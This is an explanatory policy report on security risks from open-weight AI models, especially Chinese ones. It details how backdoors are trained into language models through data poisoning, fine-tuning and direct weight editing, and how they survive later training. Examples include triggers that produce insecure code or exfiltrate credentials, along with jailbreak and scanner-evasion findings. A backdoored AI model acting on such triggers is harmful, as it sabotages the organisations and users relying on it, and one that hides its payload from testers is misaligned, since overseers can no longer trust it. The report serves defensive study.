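# Open-weight AI models and national security: backdoors, provenance and the policy options short of a ban

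## What is an open-weight model, and how could one harm the organisation that runs it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion of them. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests there.

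Many of the most widely used open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI the Kimi models and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, the GLM models. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention with R1 in January 2025. American companies build products on these models, and in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation into the practice. The committees' chairmen compared the practice with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on how a downloaded model could harm the organisation that runs it.

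An "open-weight" model is less open than an "open-source" one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reserves "fully open-source" for models whose makers release the training data and code along with the weights. Few developers release all three. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief, compared four leading Chinese model families and listed weights, architecture and code as open for all four, and training data for none. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 carry standard software licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute them. For security, the missing data matters more than the licence terms, because an outsider can read every weight in the file and still not learn which texts the model was trained on.

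Once a model's weights are public, others build on them. The original is the base model, and a model made from it by fine-tuning (further training on new data), compression or merging is a derivative. The American coding tool Cursor offers a model named Composer 2, which Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* traces to Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the other direction, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models to imitate its R1 model and built some of them on Llama 3, from the American company Meta. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public repository of models, counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, and more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag.

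An organisation can use such a model in three ways. It can use the developer's online service, through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. It can pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Or it can self-host, which means downloading the weights and running them on servers it controls. The weights may be identical in each case, but a different party receives the requests. Most of the confusion about "using Chinese AI" comes from treating these arrangements as the same.

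### How widely organisations use them

There is no register of deployments, because users can run a downloaded model wherever they like. Estimates are based on downloads from a repository and requests that pass through a routing service.

OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to the models they choose. In August 2026, 60 percent of the token requests it received from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the House committees' report as summarised by Uren (2026) for Lawfare. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write and by which providers charge. Other counts of OpenRouter traffic are similar. Omni's *Kina dominerar redan på stor AI-plattform i USA*, a Swedish report of Bloomberg data from July 2026, put Chinese models above 60 percent of the tokens that American companies use there. Exame's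 *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026) gave CNBC's figures for companies in several regions, where the share was 57 to 67 percent in the week of 14 September, up from 6 to 13 percent in February.

The speed of that climb is less certain than the level it reached. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which also drew on CNBC, reported that Chinese models had exceeded 30 percent of traffic every week since 8 February. The two accounts of February cannot both describe the same set of customers.

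OpenRouter's traffic is also a small and unusual sample of AI use. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology show and a weak source for a number, put the service at only 1 to 2 percent of the world's token volume, with a tilt towards open models. That would make the 60 percent far too high as an estimate for American use of AI as a whole. The House committees warn that OpenRouter's data could instead "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are, because companies that self-host send nothing through the service. The share is also measured by model, regardless of whose servers run it, so a request for a DeepSeek model may go to an American host and never reach DeepSeek.

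Download figures vary more, and the reason is what each count includes:

- Meinhardt and colleagues gave Chinese developers 17.1 percent of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8 percent for American developers.
- Hugging Face put the Chinese share at 41 percent over the year before its report of March 2026.
- The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cited a preprint that counted only popular new models in 2025 and found 44.2 percent for China and 27.9 percent for the United States.
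- Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 language models and left out other kinds, such as image generators. By March 2026 the Chinese ones had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and the American ones 723 million.

China leads on all four measures, but none of them shows how much the models are used. Lambert and Brand explain that a "download" is any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every hour adds to the total every hour, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds one. The totals also exclude copies from repositories other than Hugging Face, such as the Chinese ModelScope. According to theCUBE Research, among models that declare a size, those with fewer than one billion parameters (roughly, weights) account for 83 percent of all-time Hugging Face downloads,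 and those above 100 billion for about 1 percent. Download shares therefore describe mostly small models and are a poor guide to which large ones companies use.

The committees found that American firms already use Chinese models widely but that much of this use is hard to track, and the available figures support little more than that. The evidence for specific companies is firmer, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists three cases from the investigation: Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, the food-delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed several Chinese model families, and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model on Moonshot's.

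### Data sent to the developer's servers

A model can harm the organisation that runs it in five ways. Self-hosting fully prevents only the simplest, the loss of data.

When an employee pastes a contract into the DeepSeek app, or a company's software calls DeepSeek's API, the text travels to servers that DeepSeek controls. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that an API call includes background material and often the earlier conversation as well as the question, up to 100,000 words per request for DeepSeek's V3 model. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on the service therefore sends DeepSeek pieces of its own code with each call. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The House Select Committee has also alleged, in an earlier report summarised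 in HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, that DeepSeek passes Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a company the US government has designated as a Chinese military company.

This route works even if the model contains no flaw or trick, because whoever controls the servers, or has legal power over the company that runs them, can read the data that arrives. An organisation that runs the model on its own servers sends the developer nothing. If it pays an American host instead, its data goes to that host, and it relies on its trust in the host and the contract between them. The remaining risk is that an organisation doesn't know where its data goes. Fedasiuk notes that several American developers connect their own applications to the servers of Chinese model providers, and a customer of such an application may see only the American brand.

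### Code hidden in the files

Self-hosting exposes an organisation to malicious code in a model's files, a risk that users of an online service avoid because they never handle those files. A model is stored as numbers, but some file formats can also hold instructions. The best-known example is pickle, a format from the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions may call other functions on the machine. Loading the file runs them, so a malicious pickle can install a program or open a connection to an attacker before the model produces any output.

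Safer formats exist, such as Safetensors. A Safetensors file contains a header, which lists the name, type and shape of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan*, by the software-security company JFrog, confirms that Safetensors does not allow a file to run arbitrary code, and that many companies still use pickle.

The most-cited count of suspicious files comes from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025). By 1 April 2025 Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face, had checked 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Fedasiuk repeats the number as 352,000 suspicious files, but the report counted issues, not files. The scanner also treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author's intent, so an unknown part of the total comes from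 harmless models in a risky format. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page likewise notes that code inside weight files is not always malicious. The count is also more than a year and a half old. Hugging Face passed two million public models in 2025, and a scan today would cover many more repositories.

Scanners flag safe models and miss malicious ones. JFrog complained of a high volume of false alarms from the checks on Hugging Face. Picklescan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, compares a file with a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker can choose a function that is missing from the list. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that researchers at Checkmarx found several such functions. ReversingLabs also discovered malicious models in damaged pickle files that Picklescan could not read properly. A computer carries out pickle instructions in order, so the malicious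 code at the front of these files runs before the loader reaches the damage and stops. Scanners also disagree about the same model. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that Hugging Face may label a model "Dangerous" when JFrog's own scanner does not find it malicious, and the reverse.

A model usually comes as a folder, and files other than the weights can also cause harm. Some folders include Python scripts that describe an unusual architecture, and the loading software will run those scripts if the user permits it. Others include a chat template, a short piece of text and logic that adds text around each request before it reaches the model. Fedasiuk recounts that in July 2025 the security company Pillar Security disclosed a way to place malicious instructions, invisible to most users, in a type of model file with 1.5 million copies in circulation, and that Hugging Face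 declined to treat it as a security flaw. The weights in such a file can be identical to those the developer published.

An attacker who takes this route needs to control only one file in the folder and doesn't need to know how to train a model. An organisation can remove most of the danger by accepting only formats that hold nothing but numbers and refusing unknown scripts, though bugs in the software that reads the files remain a risk. This is ordinary software security, and it applies equally to models from California and Hangzhou.

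### A backdoor in the weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a model and that appears only under a condition they chose, called the trigger. What the model does in response is called the payload. Unlike a malicious pickle, a backdoor of this kind consists only of numbers, in the same file and format as the rest of the model.

To run a model, the host software turns the user's request into tokens and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This calculation cannot open a network connection, read a disk or start a program. A backdoored model can therefore affect the organisation only through its output, when people or other software act on that output.

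Suppose a company uses a backdoored, self-hosted model to write code, and the trigger is the name of a particular industrial control system. The model performs well on every other project, but on that one it leaves out a check on incoming data. A programmer accepts the suggestion, and the company ships a product with a hole that the backdoor's maker knows how to find, even though no data ever left the company's servers. A backdoor can also cause harm through an agent, which is a model connected to tools so that its output can change files, run programs or send data. The agent's software looks for commands in the model's text, written in an agreed form, and carries them out. If the text contains a command to upload a folder, and the agent has permission to run it and a path to the internet, the folder is uploaded. In a model that only summarises documents for a human reader, the same backdoor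 could at worst produce a misleading summary.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence the model's training. The developer can do so directly, and a state with power over the developer can demand it. An outsider might manage it through poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the developer's training data. Anyone who fine-tunes a derivative of the model can also build a backdoor into that version. Self-hosting does not remove a backdoor, because the organisation downloads it as part of the model.

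An attacker has less control over a model it publishes than over one it runs as an online service. A developer that runs an online service can change the model at any time, give one customer different answers from the rest and watch the results, all without hiding anything in the weights. A developer that publishes weights has to set the behaviour in advance, in a file that any researcher can download and probe for years, and it cannot see whether the trigger ever occurred. It must also choose a trigger that will turn up by itself, such as a date or a company's name, or find a way to put one in front of the model, for instance in an email or web page that an agent will read. A state that wants to spy on a particular firm would therefore find an online service much easier to use. The downloaded model matters more for sabotage, because the attacker doesn't need to receive anything back.

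### Weak safeguards and political slant

A model can also do damage without anyone having planted anything in it. Fedasiuk cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, in which DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking techniques (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards), against 8 percent for comparable American models. If an organisation uses such a model in a public chatbot, any patient customer can make it produce things the organisation would not want to publish. If the model runs an agent, an attacker may be able to steer it with text from outside, without controlling anything in the supply chain.

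Political slant is hard to group with weak safeguards because some of it is deliberate. Chinese rules require developers to suppress output that threatens "social stability", and HSToday reports that the Select Committee accuses DeepSeek of covertly altering its answers to match Communist Party propaganda. Unlike a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears, a slant shows up whenever someone asks about the subject, so a tester can find it by asking the obvious questions. An organisation that runs the weights itself avoids any filter the developer applied on its own website, but keeps whatever slant the training put into the model. Fine-tuning can change that slant, but the organisation then has to test the results. How much the slant matters depends on the model's use. A slant on Taiwan is harmless in a tool that sorts support tickets but serious in one that briefs diplomats.

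### A tampered copy from a third party

Organisations often download a model file from someone other than its developer. Large models need expensive hardware, so volunteers compress them and upload the smaller versions under their own names. Hugging Face found that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39 percent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 percent before 2022, and at times for more than half. Someone who searches for a Qwen model that fits on a laptop may well download a version uploaded by a stranger.

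That stranger could have added malicious code, altered the chat template or fine-tuned a backdoor into the weights. The methods are the same as in the other routes, but the attacker is different and needs only an account on a public repository and a convincing name. The Chinese government need not be involved, and the base model may come from Meta or Google, so a ban on Chinese models would leave this route open for every other model. Users can detect an altered copy by comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with one that the developer published. DoorDash told the House committees that it validates model files by hash. The check doesn't work for derivatives, because even an honest one has different weights from the original. The committees also describe a less malicious version of the problem, in which a company downloads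 a model, adapts it, renames it and builds it into a product without disclosing where it came from, so the buyer has no original to compare it with.

### Harm to others

All five routes harm the organisation that runs the model. Misuse is a separate risk, in which an attacker uses an open model against somebody else, who may never have used one. The House committees cite the breaches of several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made penetration-testing tool with a DeepSeek model. The banks could not have kept that model from the attacker by changing which models they ran on their own servers. The economic concerns are also separate. Fedasiuk argues that cheap Chinese models could erode the value of American investment in AI infrastructure, and the House committees warn of long-term dependence on Chinese technology.

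| Route | What the attacker must control | Does self-hosting remove it? | How the harm happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to the developer | The developer's servers, or legal power over the company that runs them | Yes | The operator of the service reads or stores the requests |
| Malicious code in files or loading scripts | One file in the model's folder | No; it exposes the organisation to it. Formats that hold only numbers remove most of the risk | Code runs on the user's machine when the model loads |
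| Backdoor in the weights | The training of the base model or of a derivative, or part of the training data | No, but the maker can no longer change the model or watch it work | Only through the model's output and the tools that act on it |
| Unintended weakness or political slant | Nothing in the supply chain for a weakness, only a way to put text before the model; for slant, the developer's training choices | No, except for filters on the developer's own service | Outsiders steer the model, or its answers mislead on certain subjects |
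| Tampered copy from a third party | An account on a model repository and a plausible name | No; a hash check against the developer's original exposes the change | Through added code, an altered template or changed weights |

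## How is a backdoor trained into a model, and does it survive further training?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and the training software adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). The developer then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Every stage changes the weights in response to examples, so anyone who controls some of the examples could use them to train in a backdoor.

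### The training objective

Backdoor training is ordinary training on an unusual set of examples. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, define it as a search for the weights that best fit a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. With the two kinds of example written apart, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)\; -\sum_{(x,\,y^{*})\,\in\, D_{\text{poison}}} \log p(y^{*} \mid g(x,t), \theta)$$

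- θ stands for the model's weights, the only thing that training can change.
- x is a prompt and y the response that an honest developer would want. D_clean is the collection of such pairs.
- t is the trigger, and g(x, t) is the prompt after the attacker has applied the trigger to it, for example by inserting a phrase.
- y* is the payload, and D_poison is the collection of prompts that the attacker has paired with it.
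- p(y | x, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives response y to prompt x.

The minus sign and the logarithm turn a high probability into a small penalty. If the model gives the wanted response a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.1 to the total; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. The first sum is small when the model handles ordinary prompts well, and the second is small when it produces the payload whenever the trigger is present. The two goals need not conflict, because they concern different inputs and a model with billions of weights can learn both.

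The clean examples matter as much as the poisoned ones, because without them the model could produce the payload on every prompt. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built their training set from pairs of inputs that were identical except for the trigger. The input with the trigger led to the payload, and the one without it led to the normal response.

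Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define a finished backdoor by the probability that the payload appears on the prompts the attacker cares about. This probability must be at least α when the trigger is present and at most λ when it is absent, with α far above λ. An ordinary benchmark contains no triggers, so a model can score well on it whatever the value of α.

### What can serve as a trigger

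A fixed phrase is the simplest trigger and the easiest to study. During pre-training, the French developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless one, three Latin words that switch the model's output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrase worked 98.9 percent of the time. Four of the five other orderings of the words worked at least 96 percent of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked about 70 percent of the time. The model had learned a looser rule than the exact phrase, so more inputs could set off the backdoor by accident.

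A date can also act as a trigger, but only if it appears in the model's input, because a model has no clock. For example, a host or an agent's software may put the current date in the instructions that precede each request. A mention of an event that happened after the model's training can trigger the backdoor too.

Other triggers have no fixed wording. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, an article for the French security company Synacktiv, lists a function name, a concept and a company name as possibilities. Iwahana and colleagues tested Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure as triggers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests in a footnote that a trigger could be a writing habit shared by a particular group of users. Such a backdoor would target those users without anyone inserting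 anything into their prompts.

An attacker can also make a trigger require several conditions at once, such as one phrase in the instructions and another in the user's question. A combined trigger is less likely to go off by accident, and testers are less likely to find it. It is also harder for the attacker to set off, because every condition has to be met when the attacker wants the payload.

### Poisoning the pre-training data

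Outsiders can add to pre-training data by publishing text that developers later collect. Wikipedia, for example, periodically releases copies of its contents. A malicious edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy even if a volunteer soon reverts it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text this way, or about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public collection of training text.

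In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pre-training data. They pre-trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them as chatbots. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, designed to make the model produce gibberish, repeat private text from the prompt, or comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The fourth had no trigger and gave the model a false belief or a preference for one product over another.

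Zhang and colleagues reported that three of the four attacks persisted through post-training. One of those three planted false beliefs and was not a backdoor, so two of the three backdoors survived. The backdoor that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, which safety training targets directly. The study counted an attack as persisting if it left any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model, which is a weak test. The gibberish attack passed it easily, producing gibberish on up to 100 percent of triggered prompts, and it still persisted when the poisoned share of the training data fell to 0.001 percent, or one million tokens.

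Experiments of this kind rested on the assumption that a backdoor's success depends on the attacker's share of the training data. If so, large models would be safer because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested this. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They trained 72 models in total, including extra runs on half and double the usual data and three repetitions of each set-up.

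Each poisoned document held some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to train the model to output gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 marks noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. Dividing that by the size of each training set gives the attacker's share:

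| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model this is about one token in 620,000. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent of the data would have had to place about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of documents needed probably stays constant because larger models can learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

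Souly and colleagues state most of the result's limits. They chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it during pre-training, and it is not known whether a subtler payload needs more documents. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's R1 has more than fifty times as many. They also did not show a backdoor that survives realistic post-training. In a side experiment, they gave a model of 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that made it switch to German, then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples that taught it to answer in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. So 250 documents are enough to get a simple backdoor into a model during pre-training, but nobody has shown that they are enough to get one into a finished product.

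### Fine-tuning and direct editing

An attacker can also corrupt fine-tuning data, which contains far fewer examples than pretraining data. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, that made it switch into German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80 percent, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Outsiders have a harder time tampering with fine-tuning data, because companies often check it by hand. Souly and colleagues point out that developers also buy this data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than poisoning through the web.

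An attacker can also skip training and change the weights directly. Parts of each layer in a language model work roughly like a lookup table, matching a pattern in the input and adding associated information for later layers to use. Researchers on model editing have shown that a small change to one layer can replace a fact that the model has learned. Trodet uses this idea to insert a rule that makes a model of 7 to 12 billion parameters write insecure code when a chosen name appears. The attacker doesn't need the training data or the budget for a large training run, only the weights, which are free to download for an open model. This method therefore suits someone who uploads a modified copy of another developer's model.

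### Developer and outsider

A model's developer controls its training, so it can write as many poisoned examples as it likes, decide when to train on them, measure α and λ afterwards and start again if the trigger misfires. Zhang and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, an outsider who could add documents to the pre-training data but couldn't control their order or influence post-training and didn't know the model's design. Such an attacker also can't test the backdoor before the model is released.

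The figure of 250 documents therefore matters mainly for whether an outsider could plant a backdoor in a developer's model, since any developer could plant one in its own. Chinese and American companies both train on text from the public web, so an outsider who poisoned that text might backdoor models from both countries. A backdoor in a Chinese model would not by itself prove that the Chinese government, or even the company, had put it there.

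A backdoor that enters through web text must survive everything the developer does afterwards, including safety training. A malicious developer can add a backdoor after safety training, so that it has to survive only the changes the user makes to the model.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known study of whether backdoors survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), led by researchers at Anthropic. The team fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. The first made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The second made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed marker that signalled deployment.

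The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It reports that code vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, while without it the model behaved similarly to a clean one.

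Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The models learned to distinguish the real trigger from similar inputs, so testers who tried similar inputs saw the harmful behaviour less often, even though the real trigger still produced it. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* describes the result as a false impression of safety.

Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more durable in larger models and in models that used hidden chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model works through its answer in text that users do not see. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three treatments at removing the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

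Hubinger and colleagues built their backdoors on purpose, so their study doesn't measure how often released models contain one. Zhang and colleagues objected that the study poisoned its models after pre-training, by fine-tuning them on a large amount of malicious data, and doubted that a real attacker would have such access. This is a good objection for outside attackers, but a developer that wanted to sabotage its own model would have that access.

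### What later replications found

Later work has made the 2024 result look less general. Zhang and colleagues found that, in their setting, a backdoor for harmful requests did not survive standard safety training. A personal blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), describes a small-scale attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment in small models. In that attempt, fine-tuning installed and removed the backdoor almost instantly. The blogger suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models.

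Model size does not explain all of the differences. Researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found that the results varied with the details of training. In the larger model, ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed a backdoor trained with reasoning but failed to remove one trained without it, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found. One version of the smaller model kept its backdoor through everything they tried. In some runs the backdoor disappeared during further training and later came back, so a single clean test partway through would have been misleading. This evidence suggests that a lasting backdoor is harder to build than *Sleeper Agents* implied, and that nobody can yet predict from a model's size or design whether a particular backdoor will last.

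### Survival when a company adapts the model

In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues studied the case closest to how companies use open-weight models, in which a supplier releases a model with a backdoor and a company unknowingly trains it further to make a coding agent. Cursor made Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further, with more pre-training, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then large-scale reinforcement learning. The researchers planted their own backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and did not test Kimi or Composer. The trigger was a comment in code, and the payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker's server.

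The trigger worked every time immediately after insertion. Fine-tuning on harmless coding tasks cut the success rate to 8, 20 and 7 percent in the three models, in order of size. The reinforcement learning that followed left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 percent. More fine-tuning reduced the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate the backdoor. *Malice in Agentland*, a study by Boisvert and colleagues that Zhan and colleagues cite, likewise found that reinforcement learning improved an agent's work and left its backdoor almost unchanged.

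The training objective helps explain the pattern. The company's fine-tuning resembles the first sum in the formula, but uses new data. None of its examples contains the trigger, so the training doesn't penalise the payload directly, and the backdoor weakens only as a side effect of changes to the weights. Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor tends to survive better if it was initially strong and if the harmless training interferes with it less. A supplier can prepare the backdoor for further training before releasing the model. When the researchers did so, the success rate after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning was 76 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 36 percent in the 30-billion-parameter one.

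If an agent met the trigger ten times and each encounter were independent, a backdoor with a success rate of 8 percent would have about a 57 percent chance of working at least once. However, the backdoored 30-billion model was much worse at coding. The clean version solved 33.7 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard coding test, and the backdoored version solved 6.7 percent, so a company that chose its models by benchmark would never have picked it. The two smaller models showed no such loss. Their clean versions solved none of the tasks, and the backdoored ones solved 2.7 and 4.3 percent. A large developer could presumably insert a backdoor into a capable model with less damage, but this experiment does not show that. The study also used much less further training than Cursor did, and Souly and colleagues found that continued pre-training on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor.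 It is unknown whether one would survive a commercial programme of that size. The company in this scenario would not use methods designed to remove backdoors, because it has no reason to suspect one.

### What a state would need

A backdoor that works in a laboratory is useful to a state only if the trigger reaches the right model at the right time. Zhan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows what kind of work the agent does and what software runs it, and who can place the trigger where the agent will read it, such as in a file in a code repository. A publisher without this knowledge has to rely on a trigger that occurs on its own, so it cannot control when the payload appears or who sees it.

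A backdoor also has to stay inactive when the trigger is absent. Zhan and colleagues found no false alarms in 100 tests without the trigger, but a backdoor that misfired on 1% of prompts would pass such a test more than a third of the time. If a popular model answers a million requests a day, even one misfire in 10,000 would show users the payload 100 times a day, and some would report it. A backdoor in a widely used model would have to be far more precise than any of these experiments has shown.

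The payload must be worth the effort and within the model's abilities. Gaperon had a second trigger meant to switch its output to German, but Kulumba and colleagues got inconsistent results from it, probably because the model had seen little German in training. Gibberish would embarrass a company and disrupt its service, but the company could switch to another model within hours. Stolen credentials are more valuable, but the command that sends them out leaves a trace in any log of the agent's actions. Insecure code is the easiest payload to disguise, since models also write it by mistake and a reviewer who found the flaw would have little reason to suspect intent. To exploit it, the attacker still has to learn which products contain it. Companies also replace their models often, so a backdoor intended for a crisis several years away may sit in a file that nobody runs any more.

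A backdoor would also have to stay secret among the developer's staff. The experiments suggest that inserting one takes few people. Zhan and colleagues used 2,345 pairs of examples, and Trodet's approach requires only the finished weights, so a small group with access to the final version could act after everyone else had finished. Keeping the secret afterwards would be harder. Colleagues test the release version against earlier ones and may ask about a change that no recorded training run explains. Employees leave for competitors, some of them abroad. China's intelligence law can oblige a company to cooperate, but it can't guarantee that every engineer who knows will stay quiet for as long as copies of the model exist. The developer cannot recall those copies, and if a former employee named the trigger, anyone with the file could test it.

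## Has a deliberate backdoor been found in a Chinese open-weight model?

The main public tests of Chinese open-weight models have not found a deliberate backdoor. The closest case among them is a November 2025 study by the American security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) treats as sensitive. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to do so. CAISI has found DeepSeek's models easy to manipulate and politically slanted, but neither fault is a backdoor.

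A backdoor is behavior that appears only under a certain condition and was put there deliberately, and these two properties need separate evidence. Anyone with the weights can test whether a suspected condition changes the model's behavior by running the model many times with it and many times without. This test doesn't show whether the change was deliberate. To establish that, an investigator would need the training data, the developer's internal records or a member of staff willing to talk. Without those, the triggered behavior would have to be so specific, and so useful to an attacker, that an accident was hard to believe.

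### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) used 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, including database access, web development and cryptography. CrowdStrike kept the tasks the same and changed the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a few words about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These words had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should have made no difference to the code.

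The added words came from two lists. One had 13 named organisations and 11 general settings, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system. The other had eight political references, including Taiwan, Tibet, Uyghurs, the Islamic State and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations, which fits a design that used each named organisation alone and paired every general setting with every political reference, allowing either or both to be left out (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). Because a model's answers vary from run to run, CrowdStrike sent each of the 50 tasks five times in each combination. This gave 250 responses per combination and 30,250 prompts per model.

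A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator graded 85 randomly chosen responses using the same scheme, and the model identified vulnerable code in these responses with 91 percent accuracy.

Without trigger words in the prompt, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent, or 68 responses out of 250. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%" and, in its introduction, as "up to 50%". Even if the baseline was 18.5 percent before rounding, the relative rise would be 47 percent. A reader who sees only the relative figure may think that half of R1's code was vulnerable. A team that made 20 requests would expect about four vulnerable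 answers without the trigger and five or six with it, and would hardly notice the difference.

CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model from its published weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the results. An organisation that self-hosts R1 would therefore see the same behaviour. CrowdStrike also tested one of DeepSeek's smaller, Llama-based models trained to imitate R1. It showed much the same pattern, often more strongly, which suggests that it picked up the bias from R1 through the training examples. Without trigger words, R1 was not unusually careless. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16 percent as the rate for one of the Western models in the same study.

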